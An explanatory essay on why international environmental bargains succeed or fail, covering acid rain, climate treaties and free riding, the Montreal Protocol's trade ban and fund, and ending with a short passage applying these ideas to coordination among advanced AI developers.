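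Checking the polluter's cost helps even if the victim's damage stays hidden, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result requires hidden figures on both sides. If an inspector can establish the polluter's cost, the victim can offer that cost plus a small margin, without revealing how much it values avoiding the damage. With a margin of 5, the parties lose only the deals that would have gained them less than 5 in total. The Rhine governments tried something like this when they paid shares of the cost of storing the salt, and their later quarrel over the price per ton shows that even recorded costs can be disputed.

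Scientists can measure physical damage, for example by counting dead lakes, much more easily than they can measure what a government would give up to prevent it. The critical loads of 1994 avoided part of this problem by replacing the value of the damage with a physical limit that scientists could map. Negotiators no longer had to decide what a Swedish lake was worth, but they still had to decide how much of the gap between actual deposition and the limit to close, and by when. Each government could still hold out over those decisions.

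Britain changed its mind between 1985 and 1994 partly because the science had improved, but also because alternatives had become cheaper. Halkos and Hutton estimated that more than 80 percent of the cuts in the new protocol would have to come from burning less sulphurous fuel rather than from cleaning the fuel or its smoke. By then, British electricity companies were building gas-fired power stations for commercial reasons, so the government could promise a much larger cut than the one it had refused, at a much lower cost.

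## Climate change: why countries stay out of a bargain that would benefit them all

Climate change is simpler than acid rain in one way, because carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere. A tonne from Norway does the same harm as a tonne from India, so countries don't need to trace whose emissions land where. But a country that cuts its emissions also protects every other country, including those that cut nothing. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because people enjoy it whether or not they helped provide it.

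Earlier bargains stalled because nobody had settled who was liable, governments hid facts, or a deal was hard to arrange and ratify. Even if none of these problems applied to the climate, and governments could bargain for free and bind themselves to whatever they signed, they could still achieve very little because no government has to join the talks.

### Deciding whether to attend

The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson modeled this problem in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000). Each party first decides independently whether to join the bargaining. Those who join bargain without transaction costs, as the Coase theorem assumes, and choose whatever is best for them as a group. Those who stay out contribute nothing but still benefit from the result.

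Suppose a project costs 25 and is worth 10 to every country. Two countries would not pay for it, because it is worth only 20 to them together. Three would, at 8⅓ each, and if more attend the negotiations, each pays less. If there are only three countries in the world, each has good reason to attend, because the project will not happen if any of them stays away.

Now add a fourth. If the other three attend, a country that stays at home gets the full 10, whereas by attending it would pay a quarter of the cost, 6¼. If only two others attend, staying at home kills the project and loses the country the 1⅔ it would have gained. Three countries attending while one stays away is an equilibrium, and an efficient one, but the countries are identical and nothing tells them which should stay at home. If they all reason alike, each attends with a probability p that leaves it indifferent:

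3p²(1 − p) × 1⅔ = p³ × 6¼.

The left side is the chance that exactly two of the other three countries attend, times what a country then gains by attending. The right side is the chance that all three attend, times what the country would then pay without gaining anything. The solution is p = 4/9. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of countries.

| Countries | Chance that each attends | Chance that the project goes ahead | Joint gain if it does |
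|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | 44% | 23% | 15 |
| 6 | 20% | 9% | 35 |
| 20 | 4% | 4% | 175 |

As the number of countries grows, the project becomes more valuable and less likely to happen. In a large group, a country's attendance is less likely to decide the outcome, and the country is more likely to pay for something it would have had anyway. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, proved a similar result for a game in which contributors lose their money if too few others contribute. Even in the best equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy, both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows. When the good needs six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, nobody contributes in a group of more than 22.

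Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs upset the efficient equilibrium. They also sketched how coercion could restore efficiency, but this is of little use where no authority can coerce states.

### Fetching the country that stayed away

Countries that have joined a bargain could offer a better deal to one that stayed out. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) examines this possibility. If four countries have 10 units each, and every unit contributed to a common fund returns 0.4 to each of the four, then each ends with 16 when all contribute everything. If one stays out while the others still contribute everything, it ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. The total is then 58 instead of 64, so the three can offer the absentee a share of the missing 6 to join. Splitting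 the 6 equally among all four gives the latecomer 23.5 and the others 13.5 each, which brings the total back to 64.

Okada proves that if talks are unlikely to break off, there is an equilibrium in which everyone attends immediately and divides the gain fairly. Under a further condition, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium of the type he studies. This answers Dixit and Olson, but it assumes that the parties can write binding contracts at no cost. In the example, the latecomer also does much better than the 16 it would have got by attending from the start, so each country would prefer to be the latecomer. Waiting also harms the climate, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the meantime.

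Defenders of Coase also object that if nobody can keep free riders from enjoying a good, property rights are not well defined and the theorem does not apply. To answer this objection, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, considered a good whose owner can exclude others. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Buying the good cable together would leave each family 8 better off. But if one family refuses to negotiate a joint purchase, it can wait for the other to buy a cable and then bargain for access at half of what access is worth. The buyer then does best with the poor cable, which leaves it 5 better off, while the family that refused gains 10, more than it would have gained from the joint purchase.

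The example assumes that a family can make itself unable to receive offers, and that it cannot make any of its own in the meantime. Ellingsen and Paltseva acknowledge that the second assumption is debatable. They show in *Confining the Coase Theorem* that voluntary participation is also why Coase's result is guaranteed only between two parties. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover climate negotiations, which involve nearly two hundred governments.

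People in laboratory experiments do somewhat better than the theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) reports an experiment in which subjects fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson's model implies, particularly in larger groups. Letting them talk beforehand hardly helped. Okada cites another experiment, by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in which groups of four could set up an institution to provide a public good. About three-quarters of the successful institutions included all four members, because subjects were reluctant to go ahead while someone stayed outside. Anyone who expects the others to refuse has less reason to stay out, but this requires the others to be willing to give up a profitable deal out of resentment.

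### A treaty among a hundred countries

Governments can also leave a treaty after joining it. The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental treaties around this problem, beginning with *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Since no court can hold a state to a treaty, the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The simplest version of the theory needs only arithmetic. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, credit it to a 1999 paper by Barrett.

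Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country acting alone won't cut, because its cost would exceed its own benefit. Treaty members do whatever is best for the members as a group. With k members, each country's cut gives the group a total benefit of 3k, so the members cut only if 3k is at least 10, which requires at least four members.

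| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 1,450 |
| 50 | 140 | 150 | 14,500 |
| 100 | 290 | – | 29,000 |

With four members, each gets 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other three would no longer find it worthwhile to cut, and the leaver's net gain would fall to 0, so it stays. With five members, each nets 5, but a member that leaves gets 12 because the other four keep cutting. The fifth member therefore leaves, and so would any member of a larger treaty. The stable treaty has four members and produces a total gain of 1,160, or 4 percent of the 29,000 available if every country took part.

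The number of treaty members is the cost of a cut divided by one country's benefit from it, rounded up, regardless of how many countries there are in the world. Large treaties therefore hold together when there is little to gain from them. If each cut gave every country 9 instead of 3, two members would be enough, and the treaty would achieve 2 percent of the possible gain. If each cut gave every country only 0.15, the treaty would need 67 members and would achieve 67 percent of the possible gain, but full cooperation would be worth just 500.

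Even four members may be too many to expect, because identical countries again have no way to settle which four should join. Hong and Karp work out what happens if each country joins with the same probability. In the example above, their formula puts that probability at about 1 percent, so four or more countries join less than 2 percent of the time.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The number four comes from assuming a constant cost and benefit. A chapter published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes a version of Barrett's model in which each further cut costs a country more than the last. With ten countries, the stable treaty has three members and raises total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. With other cost and benefit curves, anywhere from none to all of the countries join. In all these versions,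 when there are many countries, a treaty either has few members or achieves little more than they would have done separately.

The pessimism arises mainly because a country that leaves a large treaty is punished only mildly. The other members keep cutting emissions as before or cut slightly less, so the country that left is barely affected. Most replies to Barrett involve a stronger reaction to leaving.

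Countries that meet year after year could threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheats. In the example, a country that stops cutting while 99 others continue gets 297 instead of 290. If the others then stopped for good, it would lose 290 every year, so any patient government would keep cutting. But the other 99 would get nothing if they carried out the threat, and 287 each a year if they forgave the cheat and kept cutting, so the cheat can expect forgiveness. This is why Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, rejects the standard result that patient players can sustain any agreement. Countries often renegotiate treaties, and a threat that everyone would want to renegotiate away is not believable. Full cooperation can survive this objection between two countries, but it may not among three or more. Barrett similarly criticizes economists who assume that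 one exit would make all the others abandon cooperation.

Countries in Barrett's model assume that if they leave a treaty, nobody follows. They would do better if they were farsighted, with each looking ahead to where the exits would stop. A treaty of eight would then hold. If one member left, the remaining seven would not be stable, and members would keep leaving until four were left. The first to leave would end up with a payoff of 12, less than the 14 it had as a member. By the same reasoning, treaties of 12, 16 and so on are stable, up to the full treaty of 100. If a country left the full treaty, three others would follow, and it would end up with 288 instead of 290.

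Full cooperation is therefore possible under a seemingly small change of assumption, that countries expect one exit to set off others. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether exits actually have that effect. When the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, no other country followed, as countries in Barrett's model would have expected.

Members can also pay outsiders to join. Starting from a treaty of four, a fifth country needs 7 to offset its loss from joining. Its cuts would bring the four existing members 3 each, or 12 in all. If each paid 1.75, each would end with 3.25 instead of 2. But any of them could then leave and get 12 from the cuts of the remaining four. Payments therefore work if some countries have promised never to withdraw, and no one can enforce such a promise. Barrett concludes that side payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation a treaty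 can sustain. They are useful for dividing a gain fairly among countries that have some other reason to stay.

Cheaper technology can reduce the total gain in this model. If research halves the cost of cutting emissions to 5, two members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and the total gain falls from 1,160 to 590. Every country cuts for its own sake, without a treaty, only when the cost drops to 3 or less. Hong and Karp show that if countries instead join at random, nearly all of them join as the cost approaches one country's own benefit. But with 20 countries, each joins more often than not only if the cost exceeds its own benefit by less than 0.004 percent.

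In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) found that a climate treaty does worse if it sets members' investment in clean technology as well as their emissions. A country that has invested can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Countries anticipate this and invest too little before each round of talks, so a long agreement is valuable because it postpones the next round. In their model, only a large group commits itself for the long term. If a member drops out, the rest sign a short agreement and wait for it to return, and the prospect of losing the long agreement keeps members in. A treaty that covers investment directly prevents underinvestment, but it also removes this deterrent, and most countries then free ride. The deterrent does not rely on irrational threats, but it does require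 governments to plan their energy investments around the next negotiation.

### Kyoto and Paris

Governments negotiate over the climate within a permanent framework, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. It has a secretariat, reporting rules and yearly conferences, which are much of what Keohane expected a regime to supply. Its first treaty with numerical targets was the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, in which industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no targets.

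A few months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited US emissions but not those of developing countries. Like the laboratory subjects, the senators would not go ahead while others stayed outside. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, let its emissions grow far beyond its target, and withdrew before the final accounting. Its environment minister said that staying in would have cost about C$14 billion in emission credits. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new targets for the years after 2012. The targets for those years covered at most about 15 percent of world emissions.

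Kyoto required countries that missed their targets to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a further 30 percent. A country could avoid this penalty by leaving or by declining a target for the next period. In the 2000 article, Barrett criticized the negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables and giving little thought to participation and enforcement. He warned that the protocol might never come into force or might not last. Almost all the countries that remained met their first targets, some of them by buying credits, but this record means little because countries that would have missed their targets could leave. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that tightening Kyoto's generous limits would not help unless a new treaty enforced both membership and compliance.

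The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each government chooses for itself. Governments must submit a new pledge every five years, and each is supposed to go further than the last. They have to report on their progress, but the agreement does not penalise them for missing their targets. Nearly every country joined. This is consistent with Barrett's theory, because countries have little to gain by leaving a treaty that requires little of them. He wrote that free riding in such a treaty takes the form of every party doing too little.

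The UN Environment Programme reported in November 2025 that world emissions of all greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect, rose 2.3 percent in 2024 to 57.7 billion tonnes. If governments carried out all their pledges, emissions in 2035 would be about 15 percent below the 2019 level. Keeping warming to 2°C would require a cut of 35 percent, and keeping it to 1.5°C would require 55 percent. The agency expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments kept their pledges, and 2.8°C under the policies then in place.

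These figures improved on earlier ones, partly because of changes in method, and free riding doesn't explain the whole gap. A government may also do too little because it cares more about the next election than about the climate in 2050, or because it cannot persuade voters to accept a fuel tax. Barrett's model also doesn't explain why the European Union has cut its emissions by more than a third since 1990, even though no treaty could punish it for doing less. Cheap solar power, worries about imported gas and voters who want action for its own sake probably explain much of that cut.

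The US withdrawals also fit the free-rider model poorly. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after President Donald Trump's administration gave notice. On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the country out of the 1992 framework convention. That exit takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice, so the United States was still a party in December 2026. Lawyers disagree on whether a later president could rejoin the convention without a new Senate vote. A free rider wants other countries to cut emissions while it saves money, but Trump denies that any country's cuts would bring much benefit. US membership has also changed with the party in the White House, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions have stayed much the same.

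Free riding helps explain why the United States could leave the Paris Agreement so easily. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that states must prevent serious climate harm whatever treaties they belong to, but the United States could leave without losing any trade, money or protection that it valued. A UN agency estimates that its departure adds about 0.1°C to the warming expected under countries' pledges, and all countries share the resulting harm.

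### Making it costly to stay out

Members can try to make staying out less attractive by restricting trade with outsiders. In the example, a country saves 7 by not joining, the cost of 10 less its own benefit of 3. Suppose each member's restrictions cost every outsider 0.2. With four members, an outsider loses only 0.8, which is too little to make it join. Once there are more than 35 members, the loss exceeds 7 and every outsider wants to join. Trade penalties therefore create a tipping point, and the hard part is getting the first few dozen countries to join.

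The members must also be willing to carry out the threat, and they may hesitate because lost trade hurts them too. They are more willing when they fear leakage, in which dirty industries move to countries without climate rules and sell their goods back. Restricting those goods protects the members' own factories. Barrett observed that leakage therefore makes a trade penalty more believable, although it also makes it harder for one country to act alone. The treaty that protects the ozone layer used such restrictions. Barrett doubted that they would suit the climate, because making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and nobody could work out the emissions behind every traded good.

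William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a way to get countries to join. Club members would all adopt the same minimum carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide, and put a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff would be the same for every product, nobody would have to measure the carbon emitted in making each one. Nordhaus tested the idea in a computer model of 15 world regions, each of which joined if it was in its interest, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no group that made much more than minimal emissions cuts was stable. Small tariffs were enough to bring nearly every region into a club with a low carbon price. At $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even at the highest tariff.

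The simulation supports Barrett's diagnosis and offers a remedy, but Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. A flat tariff on non-members would break existing trade rules, and a large country facing one would probably respond with its own. The "Climate Club" that the G7 group of rich democracies announced in 2022 uses the same name but does not penalize outsiders. Its dozens of members discuss how to clean up heavy industry.

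The current test is the European Union's carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which is narrower than Nordhaus's tariff. European factories must hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Since 1 January 2026, importers of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a matching charge on the emissions from making those goods. Limiting the charge to a few basic products avoids much of the measurement problem that worried Barrett. Under rules amended in October 2025, importers start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027, and those bringing in less than 50 tonnes of most of these goods a year are exempt. The charge starts small because European producers still get most of their permits free and importers receive a corresponding discount. The free permits are due to end by 2034.

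The charge gives foreign governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because importers can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the full European price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the charge is €150, and all of it goes to Europe when the exporting country has no carbon price. If that country charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, it collects €60 and Europe gets the remaining €90. In 2025 Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium. Both countries also had other reasons, so the European charge was only part of the cause.

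The EU's carbon border charge still reduces the payoff from staying out much less than a club tariff would. A country loses nothing if it sells Europe none of the goods covered, such as steel and fertiliser. A country that does export these goods can send Europe the output of its cleanest plants and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to goods made from steel and aluminium, such as machinery, which would bring more exports under it.

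Outsiders can also fight the charge instead of adapting to it. Russia brought a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India has objected that the charge makes poorer countries pay for a problem that richer ones mostly caused. The United States used its bargaining power in trade talks, where the EU was mainly trying to limit American tariffs. In a joint statement of August 2025, the Commission promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applies the charge.

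## The ozone layer: a treaty that made joining worthwhile

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the chemicals that destroy ozone, and together they have almost stopped using those chemicals. They did this even though protecting the ozone layer, like protecting the climate, is a public good, which may give countries a reason to free ride.

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and plankton. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap gases that do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood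 Rowland predicted this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was vanishing each spring.

Few companies made CFCs. The United States had five producers, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments had to control a limited number of chemical plants, whereas almost every vehicle, farm and power station adds to climate change.

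### What a cut was worth to the United States

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 percent would prevent about 990,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. Officials valued those lives at about $1.3 trillion. Industry estimated that a freeze would cost about $1 billion.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) compared a treaty with American action alone. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and count only costs and benefits to the United States.

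| | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| The members of the Montreal Protocol cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

While a country in the climate example got back only 3 of every 10 it spent on a cut, the EPA's figures imply that the United States would get back more than 650 for every 10, even if no other country acted. Sunstein (2007) points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that acting alone was worthwhile for the United States and some other countries. Such a country has no reason to free ride. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, without a treaty.

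These benefits depend heavily on how one values people not yet born. The economist Stephen DeCanio writes that the administration adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, and that any reasonable comparison then overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Discounting the future more heavily would shrink the benefits a great deal, but acting alone would still be worthwhile unless they were overestimated by a factor of more than 65. Costs could also be higher. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, later put the cost of ending CFC production by 1996 at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. That estimate covered a complete phase-out rather than the smaller cut the EPA had assessed, but was still less than a tenth of the EPA's estimate of the benefit from acting alone.

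According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the White House's own cost-benefit analysis helped settle a dispute within the government, and President Ronald Reagan overruled opponents in his Cabinet.

So the bargain was easy for the United States, which wanted a treaty to secure other countries' cuts, worth another $2.2 trillion to it. Those cuts were harder to get. Orszag and Dinan (2008) note in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was much more reluctant to accept limits. Poorer countries used small amounts of CFCs but expected to use much more as their people bought refrigerators. The protocol let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. About 3.7 billion people lived in such countries, so if every country had reached that limit, together they would have used 1.1 million tonnes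 a year, roughly as much as the whole world used in 1986.

### Dated cuts from a fixed baseline

The 1987 text required members to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, and then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. Because the baseline year was already over, no country could earn a larger allowance by raising its output during the talks. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a rule issued that December, gave American companies 30 days to report what they had made, imported and exported in 1986.

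Members can also speed up the protocol's cuts without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds those who voted against it. This is a rare exception to the rule that a majority of states cannot bind one that refuses, although a country can still withdraw from the protocol. Members have so far made these changes by consensus. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which each government has to ratify.

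### The trade ban as a tipping game

From 1990, members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could no longer sell to them. They later stopped importing non-members' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained CFCs. The ban kept production from moving to countries without limits, and it made staying out expensive. (Some proposals for AI agreements copy it.)

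An example with ten equal countries shows how this changes a country's choice. Joining means making a cut that costs a country 5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. This leaves the country 2 worse off, so without a trade ban each would rather stay out. Now suppose a ban stops trade between members and non-members, and each country loses 1 for every country it can no longer trade with. The table leaves out the benefit from other countries' cuts, which a country gets whether or not it joins.

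| Other countries that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 |

The first country to join loses its trade with all nine others, so no country wants to be first. Once six others have joined, a country does better by joining than by staying out, and its advantage from joining grows with each new member. The two stable outcomes are no members and ten members. If exactly six countries belong, each member has only five fellow members and would rather leave, while each outsider could join six members and would rather do so. The treaty could then collapse or grow to ten, depending on whether a member leaves or an outsider joins first.

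With n countries, a net cost of joining c and a trade loss t for each lost partner, a country joins when the number of other members m satisfies

m > (n − 1)/2 + c/2t.

A payment that covers c lowers the number of other members needed to make joining worthwhile, in this case from six to five. The ban therefore makes side payments more effective. The order in which countries join also matters, because real countries differ in size and losing trade with a large economy hurts more. A few large members can lead many small countries to join.

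Requiring a minimum number of ratifications solves the problem of going first. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when seven countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early loses nothing while it waits, because it has no cuts to make and no ban to enforce. If a seventh country ratifies, each member has six others with it and wants to stay. Ratifying can therefore never leave a country worse off than holding back, and may leave it better off.

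To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement mattered more, because a trade ban imposed by eleven small countries would have put little pressure on non-members. When the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, its members used roughly four-fifths of the world's CFCs.

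Customs officers could identify the banned goods, which made the threat more believable. Members considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but concluded in 1993 that this was impractical.

### Paying for the cuts and checking them

In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra costs poorer ones face in giving up the chemicals, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion for projects and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

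Barrett's objection to side payments is weaker here, because a country that took the money and left would lose later payments and face the trade ban.

Donors still haggle over the total. In November 2026, after talks that ran into the early hours, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, by the Multilateral Fund's figures. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the members' own expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed budget was little more than half the panel's lowest estimate.

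That panel, which covers technology and economics, is one of three that advise the members. The others assess the science of the ozone layer and the effects of losing it. Many of the technology experts come from companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know which substitutes work and roughly what they cost. Members allow exemptions for uses with no good substitute, but a government that asks for one has to convince engineers who may have already solved the problem in their own plants. The panel reduces the private information that can make bargaining fail, though experts from industry may favor their employers.

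Under the non-compliance procedure, a country that expects to miss a target can report itself, and a committee of ten governments works out a plan with it. Members can then offer money, issue a warning or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, which could expose it to the trade restrictions. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Members restricted its exports of the chemicals and tied financial help to progress. Russia objected to the restrictions but closed its CFC plants by the end of 2000, with donors paying for much of the work. A country that left the treaty to escape a penalty, as countries could under Kyoto, would face the trade ban. Members still use the procedure regularly and adopted nine decisions under it at their 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

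### The state of the ozone layer

The protocol has 198 parties, counting the European Union, and they have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. Without the bans, the ozone layer would have been completely depleted by 2060, according to NASA projections cited in Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected*.

Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of the year.

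The size of the Antarctic hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery, because it varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to the UN's weather agency, WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but the American agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. A NASA scientist estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

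The treaty's one large gap is that its limits don't cover feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent of these would leak and that companies would need less of them over time. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put leakage at about 3.6 percent for most feedstocks and report that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. They measure recovery by the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions, which they estimate would return to their 1980 level in 2066 if leakage fell to 0.5 percent, but not until 2073 at present rates. Governments discussed feedstocks in 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

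### Unreported CFC-11 from eastern China

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at NOAA, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam, had slowed by about half after 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so the concentration should have kept falling steadily. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. They could not explain the rise by leaks from old refrigerators and buildings, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. Measurements in Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

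Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam companies. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source using readings from stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, both downwind of China. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. No station was well placed to detect the rest.

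China inspected thousands of businesses, destroyed illegal equipment, prosecuted some producers and promised more monitoring. Its officials reported finding far less illegal production than the air measurements implied. Other members questioned China publicly and asked their expert panels to investigate, but did not formally find it in breach of the protocol. Even so, by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had dropped by around 18,000 tonnes a year from their 2014–2018 average. Scientists expect little delay to the recovery of the ozone layer, provided the emissions do not resume.

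The trade ban and the fund gave China's government good reasons to belong to the treaty, but they did little to stop a foam maker from buying a cheaper ingredient. The reporting rules did not reveal the cheating either, because they rely on what governments know and declare. Researchers detected it with instruments installed for other purposes, and no government could suppress the readings.

A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste. Its level in the air implies higher emissions than countries report. In November 2026 members encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

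### Favourable economics or good design

One explanation of the protocol's success is that it mostly required what its first members already wanted to do. The EPA's figures and the early ban on spray cans support this. In 1997, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions by more than the protocol required before its limits took effect. They concluded that the treaty may largely have formalized what countries would have done anyway.

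The evidence that the treaty's design mattered comes from countries that were not original members. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined in 1991 and 1992, after the others had created the fund. Taiwan is an even better test because it could not join and so had no claim on the fund. It still phased out CFCs on the treaty's schedule, because the protocol let members trade normally with nonmembers that could show they were following its rules.

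The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the treaty changed the economics. Chemical companies had done little to develop substitutes while they doubted that anyone would buy them. The treaty's scheduled cuts guaranteed a market, and DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes then turned out better and cheaper than many users had expected, which made it easier to tighten the cuts. Even so, favourable economics probably explain why rich countries signed a treaty at all, while the ban and the fund explain much better than the economics why countries with less to gain followed them.

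The Kigali Amendment of 2016 applies the same design to a harder problem. It limits hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so a country that cuts them gets only a small share of the benefit, as it does with carbon dioxide. By November 2026, according to allAfrica, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. They included the United States, whose Senate had opposed a treaty like Kyoto but approved this one by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. A ban on trading HFCs with non-members starts in 2033. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

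The Kigali Amendment suggests that the Montreal Protocol's design can work for a greenhouse gas, but the economics helped here too. American companies held patents on the replacements for HFCs and lobbied for the amendment, whereas many coal and oil companies would lose their main business if the world stopped burning these fuels.

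## Advanced AI: could developers and those at risk strike a bargain?

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the AI systems that people now use in almost every country. The same system can write software, advise a patient and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. If it goes wrong, it can harm people who never used it and live far from the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, which at worst would mean losing control of a system; and wider damage to society, for example to jobs.

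Bengio and colleagues describe the problem in economic terms. A company that spends heavily on safety bears the cost, but many of the people it protects are strangers, and a less careful rival may take its customers. Countries face a similar problem if they doubt others will match their precautions. Without strong international coordination, governments also find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities or firms that move to escape strict rules.

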